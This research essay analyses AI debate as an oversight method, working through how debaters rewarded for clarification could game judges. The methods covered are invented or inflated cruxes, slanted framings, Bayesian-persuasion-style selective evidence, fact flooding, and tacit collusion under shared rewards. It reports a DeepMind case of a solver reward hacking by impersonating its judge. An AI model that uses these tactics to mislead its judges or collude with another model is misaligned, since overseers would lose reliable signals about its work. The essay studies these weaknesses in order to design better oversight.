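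If cruxes are rare, rewarding debaters for naming one mostly rewards them for inventing one. Suppose one judge in five has a real crux, worth 0.390 bits by the value-of-information measure. A debater that names the crux when it exists, and otherwise admits there is none, earns an average of 0.078 bits per debate. If another debater names a crux every time, and half of the judges without a real one believe it, that debater earns an average of 0.234 bits, three times as much, and two-thirds of the cruxes it gets credit for are invented. The developer could also reward debaters for correctly saying that there is no crux, but would first have to know which judges have one.

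Looking for a crux can still help a judge when the participants are honest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI advisers that disagreed about expert-level questions. The advisers identified the crux of their disagreement, reconsidered, and could adopt each other's answers. Weaker judges then reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could concede. The freedom to agree may account for as much of the gain as the cruxes do. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers broadly follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest model would threaten their method about as much as it threatens debate.

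### Convenient cruxes in the kidney debate

The most obvious convenient crux is one that the debater expects to win. Suppose the judge starts at 0.50, and the rest of the debate answers whichever sub-question A names. A's total reward is the judge's final credence minus 0.50, plus the value of the named crux in bits. This judge's real crux is whether poor sellers can freely refuse. A yes would move the judge to 0.85 and a no to 0.15, but A knows the evidence and sees only a 20% chance of a yes. A is 90% sure of showing that a legal market would raise the number of transplants, but that question would only move the judge to 0.60 or 0.40.

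| What A names as the crux | Expected reward for winning | Reward for clarification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free refusal | −0.21 | 0.390 | 0.18 |
| More transplants, described accurately | 0.08 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| More transplants, oversold | 0.24 | 0.278 | 0.52 |

If A describes both questions accurately, it earns more by naming the real crux. But A could instead persuade the judge that everything depends on transplants. If the judge then expects to move to 0.80 or 0.20, and does so once the answer comes in, A earns nearly three times as much as it would for the real crux. Clarification would have to count about four times as much as winning for A to earn more by being honest.

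An honest debater will sometimes name a crux that favours its own side, because sometimes that is the judge's real crux. Naming a favourable crux therefore doesn't prove that a debater is gaming the reward. A better test is whether the debater would have named the same crux if the evidence had pointed the other way.

Debaters can also name a question that everyone can already answer. Sabien's definition excludes such questions, because a double crux has to be something the two sides disagree about. The value-of-information measure also gives them little credit at first. Suppose the judge is 0.98 confident, on good medical evidence, that the surgery is safe, and that the judge's credence in legalizing sales would be 0.51 if it is safe and 0.10 if it isn't. Learning the answer is then worth only 0.011 bits. But if A first casts doubt on the evidence and lowers the judge's confidence in safety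 to 0.50, the same question is worth 0.153 bits, fourteen times as much. A can then defend the evidence and win the point. A judge who had never seen the evidence would benefit from hearing about it, so to tell the two cases apart, the developer needs to know what the judge believed about safety before A spoke.

A crux that restates the main question can earn even more. Few judges would accept "Would a legal market be right, all things considered?" as a crux, but a single word can make the restatement harder to notice. B might say that everything depends on whether sales are exploitative, where "exploitative" means taking advantage of people in a way that is wrong. If the judge would move to 0.05 on learning that they are and to 0.95 on learning that they aren't, the question is worth 0.714 bits. But the judge can't answer it without deciding whether the sales are wrong. The question would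 be a useful one if "exploitative" meant something the judge could assess separately, such as paying less than sellers would accept if they had other work.

Other people's opinions can serve the same purpose. In the study of AI risk, one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. It's reasonable to consider this, since the peers may have learned something new. But a judge learns nothing about kidney sales from a debater who says the question depends on what ethicists will think in ten years.

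The safest crux to invent is one that nobody can resolve. B might claim that the question depends on whether sellers would still choose to sell if they had never been poor. The judge may sincerely expect to move to 0.85 or 0.15, which earns B 0.390 bits, and no evidence will ever test that expectation. *CruxBench* gives unresolvable cruxes a score of zero, which would remove this reward. Elasky and colleagues similarly advise training debate critics by rewarding checks that could prove a claim false, rather than disagreement in general.

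But on a moral question, such a rule would also penalise honest debaters. Another judge's view might depend on whether treating a body as merchandise is wrong in itself. This judge's credence in legal sales would be 0.10 if it is and 0.90 if it isn't. Naming this crux is worth 0.531 bits to the judge, but the debater would earn nothing for it because no observation could settle it. The debater would earn more by naming the number of transplants as the crux, even though that would move this judge only to 0.55 or 0.45. An accurate description of that crux would earn 0.007 bits, and one that exaggerated its importance would earn much more.

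The rule therefore encourages debaters to present a disagreement about values as one about facts. The judge could spend months studying transplant numbers and be no closer to a verdict. Sabien's method can lead to the same mistake, because it favours questions that research can answer. Sabien suggests replacing "Should schools have dress codes?" with questions such as whether dress codes affect students' focus. The new question is useful to someone whose view depends on focus, but is irrelevant to someone who thinks students have a right to choose their clothes.

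Some disputes that sound moral are about facts or causes. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used several language models to break arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It traced disagreements about extinction and jobs mainly to causal premises, and found no significant disagreement about moral values in either. The same method might help a judge spot a missing moral premise in the kidney debate. But it relies on the arguments people give, and a debater hiding a disagreement about values would leave the moral premise unstated.

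### What *CruxBench* measures

*CruxBench* avoids several of these problems because its scores come from market prices. Dai and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should have an answer within a window of up to 30 days. A second model determined the answer and the time it became known. The score was the KL divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before that time and the average in the 24 hours after.

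The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Picking the best moment in each window with hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits. Many cruxes failed to move the market because the event they described didn't happen by the deadline, which was how 64.2% of them resolved to "no". Newer models might do better, but Dai and colleagues could not test them fairly on past events because the models might already know the outcomes.

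Small differences in wording could change the score a lot. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. When police arrested two suspects, the price rose from about 0.24 to about 0.43, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had allowed for them, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

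A vague crux sometimes scored higher than a more precise one. Another question was whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Llama-3.3-70B's crux was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans, and it scored 0.502 bits when they announced their return. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether the group's company would announce concert dates or a tour, and it scored 0.0007 bits. The models had to word their cruxes without seeing the news, but a debater can often choose a crux to fit the evidence it is about to present.

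A high score also didn't guarantee a useful crux. GPT-5.4 came third, but many of its highest-scoring cruxes concerned announcements or statements of intent rather than concrete actions. When Dai and colleagues gave outside forecasters the answers to its cruxes, one measure of their accuracy improved slightly and another didn't improve. GPT-5.4 wasn't gaming the score, since it hadn't been trained on it, but a model that had been might learn to prefer announcements, because they move prices whether or not they help anyone predict the outcome.

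### Why a judge is not a market

Dai and colleagues set out the assumptions that let them treat a change in price as the value of a crux. These assumptions are plausible for a busy market, but a debater could undermine most of them.

One assumption is that nobody can predict the direction of the next price change from the current price. If a price were predictably too low, traders could profit by buying until it rose. Dai and colleagues checked 2,088 crux resolutions and found that, at every price level, the average price afterwards was within about one percentage point of the average before. No traders correct a judge's credence. In the table above, A's oversold crux has a 90% chance of taking the judge from 0.50 to 0.80 and a 10% chance of taking them to 0.20. The judge's expected credence is therefore 0.74, so before the debate begins, A can expect to gain 0.24.

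Some judges' views may shift predictably even without a debater's influence. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines belief entrenchment as a systematic tendency to update towards the view one already favours, whatever the evidence. It measures this in language models by testing whether their starting views predict how their confidence changes. With an entrenched judge, a debater could name whichever crux seemed to support the judge's existing view and be rewarded for a change that would have happened anyway.

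Dai and colleagues also assume that a price change around the time of the answer reflects the answer. They acknowledge that other news can interfere, but in a market such news mostly coincides with the answer by chance. A debater can deliberately give its most persuasive speech just as the judge learns the answer. If the answer alone would move the judge's probability from 0.50 to 0.53, but the answer and speech together move it to 0.80, the crux gets credit for 0.278 bits instead of 0.003.

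*CruxBench* relies on events to determine the answers and on many questions to average out flukes. In a debate, a debater can choose questions it expects to win and present only the evidence that helps its side. Averaging over more debates doesn't remove this bias, because the model has the same incentive in every one.

### Telling gaming from ignorance

A debater that names the wrong crux may simply not know the right one. Reber and colleagues found a mismatch between predicted and actual cruxes that suggests how easily this could happen. They collected nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games, and about 30 for each of 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They counted a sub-question as a crux if the forecasts disagreed on it and its answer might have changed their conclusions. They then asked a model to predict these cruxes without seeing the forecasts, and grouped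 predicted and actual cruxes with the same meaning.

For the basketball games, only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Shuffling the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random would have given 39.2%. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that forecasts would differ on whether free throws would be decisive. They actually differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

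Differences in detail explain part of the mismatch. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, the gap between the real and shuffled overlap narrowed from 24.7 percentage points to 16.4. They also weighted every crux equally, so the predictions may have missed mostly minor ones. A predicted crux that matched nothing could still be a sensible question about the game. But models were at most marginally better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model's forecasts. A debater that has to guess the crux of a human judge it has just met may well do no better.

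This makes a single wrong crux poor evidence of gaming. Suppose honest debaters name the wrong crux 80% of the time and gaming debaters 95% of the time. If a judge starts out thinking the two kinds of debater are equally common, hearing one wrong crux would raise the judge's estimate of the chance of gaming from 50% to only 54%.

The direction of the mistakes is more informative. An ignorant debater's wrong cruxes should favour its assigned side about half the time. If a gaming debater's wrong cruxes do so 90% of the time, it is about 40 times as likely as an ignorant one to produce nine favourable cruxes in a set of ten wrong ones. To notice this pattern, someone would have to compare many debates and know the judges' real cruxes. Even then, the pattern might arise because a debater sincerely overrates whatever supports its assigned side. That would still be a problem, but a different instruction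 or more information about the judge might fix it without a change to the reward.

When the judge is a language model, the developer can reduce the debater's ignorance directly. Reber and colleagues found cruxes more reliably by comparing many forecasts than by asking for predictions. A developer could have the judge reason through the kidney question many times before the debate and list the points where its answers diverge. If the debater sees that list and still names a convenient crux that isn't on it, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation. But the debater might have noticed something the judge had never considered, and bringing up such points is one of the main reasons for holding a debate.

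## Framing that steers the verdict while seeming neutral

Framing is harder to challenge than a false crux because it often involves no claim whose truth someone could question. It consists of choices that someone has to make before a judge can weigh the kidney question: how to describe it, what to present first, which alternatives to include, and what the default is if neither side proves its case.

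A framing steers the verdict if the judge would have reached a different verdict under another framing they would accept as equally accurate. It seems neutral if the judge doesn't recognise it as part of anyone's argument. Judges expect advocates to choose words that favour their side, and can allow for that. But a clarification reward gives debaters credit for explaining what the question is about, so a judge may take a debater's wording as help and not correct for its slant.

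Suppose both debaters accept three facts. A legal market would provide kidneys for 1,000 more patients a year, most sellers would be in debt, and four in five sellers would later be glad they had sold, while the rest would regret it. A could sum up the debate like this:

> Most sellers would be in debt, but four in five would later be glad they had sold, and 1,000 more patients a year would get a kidney. Should the law keep forbidding a sale that buyer and seller both want?

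B could sum it up like this:

> A thousand more patients a year would receive a kidney, but most of the people giving one up would be in debt, and one in five would regret it. Should the law start letting people in debt sell their organs?

Both summaries are accurate and include all three facts. But each begins with what helps the other side and puts its own case after "but". A gives the number of sellers who are glad, and B gives the number who regret it. A ends by asking for a reason to keep the ban, while B ends by asking for a reason to lift it.

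That last difference can decide the verdict, because it determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose the judge has a credence of 0.60 that the law should allow sales, and requires whoever has the burden to reach 0.70. If A has the burden, A falls short and the ban stays. If B has it, B needs a credence of 0.70 in the ban but gets only 0.40, so sales become legal. At any credence between 0.30 and 0.70, whoever has the burden loses. A reward based on credence would be the same in both cases, because the judge's credence is 0.60 either way.

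The verdict also depends on which alternatives the debate includes. A judge might think a legal market in organs is probably better than a ban, but not better than a third option that neither debater mentions, such as paying the funeral costs of people who donate their organs after death. Debates also often leave out the option of giving no verdict. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five language models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas. In a first trial, GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers offered, and it was more inclined to stay neutral when the prompt listed neutrality as an option. Even with that option, the models took sides much more often as judges or debaters than when they answered the question directly. A judge with no settled view may therefore give a verdict because the format calls for one, and a reward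 for certainty would count that as progress.

### Definitions that carry approval or blame

In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson pointed out that many words express approval or blame as well as describing something. A speaker can change what such a word describes and keep the approval. In one of Stevenson's examples, people admire anyone they consider cultured. A speaker who tells them that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, not wide reading, redirects their admiration without giving a reason.

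A might say that a true donor is anyone whose kidney saves a stranger, paid or unpaid. The admiration people feel for unpaid donors then extends to sellers. B might say that true consent requires a decent alternative, which denies most sellers the respect people usually give to a free choice. A equivocated on "exploit", but neither debater is equivocating here, because each states one meaning and keeps to it.

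A judge can test such a definition by replacing the defined word with an invented one. "Anyone whose kidney saves a stranger, paid or unpaid, is a zorb" gives no reason to admire zorbs. But if B can explain why an agreement counts for less when the seller has no decent alternative, B's argument still works after the replacement, and the definition was just shorthand for it.

### The prosecutor's truthful investigation

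A debater can also steer the verdict by choosing which facts the judge will learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge thinks the probability that a defendant is guilty is 0.3, and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and can choose how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order. But the judge knows the method, and the prosecutor has to report the result truthfully.

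Without an investigation, the judge never convicts. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can do better with a method that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees an incriminating result correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 0.5, and convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30 are guilty.

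A could do the same in the kidney debate. Suppose the judge is 0.3 confident that poor sellers can freely refuse, and will vote for legal sales if that confidence reaches 0.5. A proposes surveying former sellers on whether they agreed to the operation. If sellers can freely refuse, the survey will favour A, and if they can't, it will still favour A three times in seven. The survey question sounds neutral, but it gives A a 60% chance of winning the vote. A question that always revealed the truth would give A only a 30% chance.

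The prosecutor in the criminal case would still earn a reward for informativeness. The judge starts with 0.881 bits of uncertainty about guilt. The investigation completely clears 40% of defendants and leaves the judge with a 0.5 probability of guilt, or one full bit of uncertainty, for each of the other 60%. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.6 bits, so the prosecutor has provided 0.281 of the 0.881 bits available.

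Those 0.281 bits don't improve the judge's decisions at all. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right about the 70 innocent defendants in every 100. After the investigation, the judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones it cleared, which is also 70. Because this judge updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, nobody can make the judge less certain on average, but a prosecutor can still steer the verdicts.

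Paying more for information can change the prosecutor's choice. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 point and each bit of information is worth w points:

steering = 0.6 + 0.281w

full disclosure = 0.3 + 0.881w

Steering and revealing everything score equally when w is 0.5. The prosecutor does best by steering when w is lower and by revealing everything when it is higher. No compromise between the two strategies beats both. For example, if a test result left the judge's probability of guilt at 0.75, the prosecutor could instead use a more precise test that left it at either 0.5 or 1, which would provide more information without losing any convictions.

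Making informativeness the main reward solves the problem in this example because the judge only needs to learn about guilt. But a moral question can support several framings that each seem to settle it. If A's framing would move the judge's probability from 0.50 to 0.90 and B's would move it from 0.50 to 0.10, both earn the same reward for reducing entropy. Even if clarification counts a hundred times as much as winning, a debater who could use either framing loses no clarification reward by choosing the one that favours its side. Removing the reward for winning would take away the motive to choose that framing, but the debater would still earn the full clarification reward for whichever one it happened to use.

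### How order and wording affect people

Training in moral argument does not seem to stop people from being swayed by differences in wording. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants had to choose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. The first programme would save 200 of them, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Some participants read the outcomes described as lives saved, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths.

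In the first scenario they read, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about lives saved, compared with 79% when it was about deaths. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%. Half of the participants were also told to reflect, to consider other ways of describing the case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer to answer, but the wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who considered themselves experts on framing effects did no better, although they were too few to rule out a modest advantage.

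The order of the cases also affected participants' judgments. Participants judged someone who diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five, and someone who saves five people by pushing a man into its path. The share who rated the two actions as morally equal was 24% when the diverting case came first and 45% when the pushing case did. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else. A debater could try something similar by asking the judge about selling blood plasma before asking about selling kidneys.

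Order had less effect on philosophers' views of general principles. With one order, 59% thought it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, and with the other, 62% did. An earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order did affect philosophers' answers to this question, so the evidence is mixed.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the disaster wordings may convey different information. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would be a good reason to prefer the safe programme. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read, which used the opposite wording. But choices there were closer to an even split. Seeing both wordings may have made people less sensitive to either, or they may just have wanted to be consistent with their first answer.

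### How wording affects AI judges

Some features of wording affect language models but not people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the two on realistic moral dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), describes four experiments, the first with 22 dilemmas and 285 Americans. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed when the question was reversed. People showed no such bias. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Comparisons between models with and without fine-tuning suggest that the bias comes from training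 them to be chatbots.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found related biases in newer models that differed from model to model. The study gave 20 dilemmas to ten models in about 1.35 million separate trials, and independently varied the wording of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. Huang measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91, made up of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question. But when the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. If such a model were the judge, debater A would want it to vote on "the law should allow sales", and debater B on "the law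 should forbid sales".

The models still had fairly stable views, since their ratings of each option on a numerical scale varied much less with the wording than their yes-or-no answers could. Asking an AI judge for a credence may therefore be safer than asking for a yes or a no, though the ratings varied somewhat too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to small changes such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

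Carro and colleagues tested speaking order in actual debates, on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. In one format, each debater wrote each round's speech without seeing the other's speech for that round. In another, they took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. When the debaters took turns, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker by more than chance could explain in five of the six pairings of models.

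Speaking second may not be the whole explanation. In the turn-taking debates, the first speaker chose its side, often to suit the judge's described character, but the real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play that character. The second speaker may therefore have more often had the side the real judge already preferred. The judge's preferences were strong, since on average it picked the same side in 86% of the debates on a given question, whoever was debating.

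Carro and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against a position. It tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own earlier view as clearer and more relevant, even though debaters were more persuasive when they argued for that view. If a reward for clarity were based on such ratings and the pattern held, training would favour arguments for positions that the debater rejects. However, the result comes from a single model's ratings, and human judges might rate the arguments differently.

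### Steering with large amounts of information

A debater can steer a judge by presenting many facts that favour one side, even if it doesn't choose its words carefully. Suppose there are hundreds of true and relevant facts about kidney markets, and debater A presents 37 that support legal sales. If each one raises the judge's odds on A's side by 5%, together they move the judge's probability for that side from 0.50 to 0.86 and earn A 0.41 bits. The judge would be right to move that far if the 37 were a fair sample of the facts, but A picked them because they favour its side.

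*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 percentage points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points. Models told to use moral reframing, which means presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than those given the simple instruction. At least in political conversation, supplying more information seems to work better than moral reframing.

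The additional information was often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with a model trained to predict persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect on open-source models, raising the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and lowering accuracy by 2.2. The false claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it said more false things but didn't persuade people any better.

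Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they restricted it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching.

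The same restriction lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. But accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, and people could hardly tell when a speaker's claims were false. A clarification reward based on how much judges feel they have learned would therefore encourage debaters to make more claims, true or not.

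Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting influence, but it wouldn't help in training, where the debater gets its reward as soon as the debate ends. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that AI is as persuasive in the outside world as it is in experiments like these. That doubt matters less for debate, because a judge who has agreed to read a whole debate is in much the same position as the participants, although they heard only one side. A word limit, such as the 200 words per speech in Carro and colleagues' debates, should reduce the advantage of saying more, but it would also force debaters to leave more out, which makes their choice of facts more important.

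### If no framing is neutral

Someone could object that no framing is neutral. A summary has to mention either the patients or the sellers first. "Sale", "market" and "paid donation" all carry some approval or blame, and keeping a ban is as much a choice as lifting it. If every framing steers the judge, a debater could be accused of steering whatever it said.

I think the premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a judge can find out whether a verdict depends on the framing without having a neutral one. The verdict could count as settled if it stays the same under every framing both sides accept as fair.

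Suppose the judge starts at 0.50 and would end at 0.70 after A's summary but at 0.35 after B's. A and B each reject the other's summary, but they agree on three other wordings, which would leave the judge at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.58. The judge would still favour legal sales under all three, but A's summary would make the judge too confident. It would also earn A 0.119 bits, about 16 times as much as the wording that leads to 0.55. If the three shared wordings instead led to 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, the judge would have no settled verdict, and any debater rewarded for producing one would be gaming the reward. The philosophers' choice between disaster programmes looks like this second case, since supporters of either programme could accept both wordings as accurate.

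A debater could reject every wording that hurts its side. A developer could make this less likely by having the debaters agree on wordings before they know which side they will argue, so that neither knows which wordings would hurt it.

A framing can also be unfair even when both debaters accept it. Two copies of the same model may share a blind spot, such as treating a free market and a total ban as the only options. People can share blind spots too. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament compensated the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Two politicians arguing about the size of the payment could both have assumed that the owners were the ones to compensate. A consistent verdict can also be wrong, because a prejudiced judge may reach the same verdict however the question is worded.

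The standard could also be too strict, because a new description sometimes ought to change a verdict. Many people turned against beating children when they came to see it as violence instead of discipline, and defenders would not have accepted that wording as fair. A debater should be free to argue for a description that its opponent rejects. B might argue that selling a kidney to pay off a debt is like pawning part of one's body. A can then dispute the comparison, and the judge's verdict may rightly depend on who has the better argument. If B instead writes "pawning" into the summary as if it were the ordinary word, the judge may never notice that the description is open to dispute.

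## Whether an opposing debater would expose the gaming

If B writes "pawning" into a neutral-looking summary, A can object. Irving and colleagues built debate on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and a similar hope applies to blurred words, false cruxes and slanted summaries. For an opponent to deter these, four premises have to hold:

1. The opponent notices the gaming.
2. The opponent earns more by pointing it out than by staying silent.
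3. The judge believes the opponent.
4. Exposure costs the debater more than the gaming earned.

All four seem to have held well enough in the Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Researchers trained a model to solve competition-style math problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted it. In one version, the solver worked alone. In another, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge decided and received the remaining share as its reward.

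When the solver worked alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It had learned to add comments in which it pretended to be the judge, and less than a third of the way through training it was doing this about 90% of the time. With a critic, the solver did not develop this habit, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

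An opponent can therefore keep a debater from gaming its judge. But this critic always earned more when the solver earned less, and the judge could check its objections by doing the mathematics. A moral debate with a reward for clarification may lack both conditions.

### Does the opponent notice?

Confusion that A creates should be the easiest form of gaming to notice. When A uses "exploit" in two senses, both uses appear in a speech that B has just read. If B is a copy of the same model, it can probably recognize the trick. B can also see that A's decomposition leaves out the objection to treating a body as merchandise, or that three items on a checklist repeat each other.

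A long argument with one hidden false step is harder for B to expose. B may be sure that something is wrong without being able to find it. Guan and Hou trained small models to judge sub-claims, but the models hardly improved. Irving wrote in an online comment that oversight experiments since the original debate paper have been too weak to detect this problem. The lack of clear cases in those experiments is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare.

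To expose a false crux, B has to know what the judge's view rests on. B can see that A's crux suits A, but so do some real cruxes. If models predict the cruxes of their own forecasts as badly as Reber and colleagues found, B may not know that the judge's view rests on something else. B can expose only some misleading framing. It will notice a summary that hurts its side, but neither debater will mention an option that both have overlooked.

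The opponent also has to notice more than the judge would alone. Elasky and colleagues tested this with untrained debaters on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A proposer gave an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and debate made no difference. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability was not enough by itself to make debate help.

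### Does it pay to object?

Rewards for winning are opposed, so B gains whatever A loses. A clarification reward can instead be shared, with both debaters getting the same credit when the question becomes clearer. B can then concede a good point without losing anything, but B also gains whenever A is credited with making the question clearer, even if A hasn't.

Take A's claim that everything depends on the number of transplants, which earns 0.278 bits when an accurate description would earn 0.029. Suppose B could convince the judge that A has exaggerated, but has no better crux to offer:

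| How the developer pays | A's reward if B is silent | B's reward if B is silent | A's reward if B objects | B's reward if B objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pay for clarity | 0.278 | −0.278 | 0.029 | −0.029 |
| Shared pay for clarity | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Shared pay for clarity, opposed pay for winning | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

B gains 0.249 bits by objecting under opposed pay, and loses 0.249 by objecting under shared pay.

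The last row adds the usual reward for winning. A expects 0.24 from that reward if the exaggeration stands and 0.08 if it doesn't, and B expects the negative of each. B still does better to keep quiet, because objecting recovers only 0.16 of the reward for winning. It would object only if winning counted at least 1.6 times as much as clarity. A would name the judge's real crux unprompted only if clarity counted about four times as much as winning. At any weighting between those two, including equal weights, A benefits from gaming the rewards and B has no incentive to object.

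B does have a reason to object if it knows of a more valuable crux. The judge's real crux is whether poor sellers can freely refuse. Under a shared reward, naming it would give both debaters 0.390 bits, and the evidence on it favours B. But B has to know that this is the real crux, and many judges may not have one. Under a shared reward, B would also gain by replacing A's false crux with another false one that the judge finds even more convincing.

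### Collusion without a conspiracy

Two debaters can collude without making a deal. If staying silent after an opponent's exaggeration scores higher than objecting, training will make silence more common, even if neither debater intends to cooperate.

In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team write that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that models that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. Their answer is to start with models that don't collude and train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". When the debaters' rewards are opposed, a debater that attacks slightly less loses slightly more, so small steps towards collusion reduce its reward. Shared rewards can reverse this, because a debater that objects slightly more often to gaming that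 raises the shared reward loses reward for it.

A shared reward can even encourage the debaters to stage a misunderstanding, in which one uses a word ambiguously and the other separates its senses. If the developer scores each speech by KL divergence and gives both debaters the total, each receives the 1.268 bits that A received alone with "exploit". Opposed rewards remove this incentive because they always sum to zero. Scoring the fall in entropy over the whole debate would also remove the gain, but it would not give B a reason to expose a false crux.

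A zero-sum reward for clarity has a serious drawback of its own. If A finds the judge's real crux, B loses 0.390 bits unless it can persuade the judge that this isn't the crux. B therefore has as much reason to attack a real clarification as a false one, and never has a reason to concede. The debaters' combined reward is also the same whether they leave the judge much better informed or baffled.

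Instructing debaters to report gaming probably won't solve the problem. In one DeepMind test, researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a solver with ordinary instructions, but during training it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy. Training rewards could presumably override an instruction to report gaming in the same way. The researchers also tried allowing draws, which makes the debate less adversarial. In preliminary trials this worked no better than training the solver alone, though they give few details.

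### Paying for exposure

A developer could keep the shared reward and add a bounty for exposing gaming. B loses 0.249 bits by objecting to A's exaggeration, so a bounty of 0.30 would make the objection worthwhile. But without an answer key, the judge has to decide whether the objection is right, so the bounty rewards any accusation the judge accepts.

Suppose A describes the minor crux honestly, so that it is worth only 0.029 bits, and B falsely accuses A of exaggerating. If the judge accepts 30% of false accusations, and accepting one removes the crux's value, B gains about 0.08 bits on average from each false accusation. The developer could penalize B for accusations that the judge rejects. With a penalty of 0.20 bits, B would lose an average of 0.06 bits from a false accusation but still gain an average of 0.03 bits from a true one, if the judge accepts 90% of true accusations.

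This works only if the judge is good at telling true accusations from false ones. If the judge accepts 60% of true accusations and 50% of false ones, any fine that discourages the false ones at this bounty will discourage the true ones too. To discourage only the false ones, the developer would have to raise the bounty to about 0.69 and set a fine nearly as large. Debaters could then earn more from an accusation than from finding the judge's real crux.

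A bounty also makes staged misunderstandings worthwhile again, since A could plant an obvious exaggeration for B to expose. The developer can remove the pair's joint gain by deducting the bounty from A's reward, which makes their rewards zero-sum, but only for accusations.

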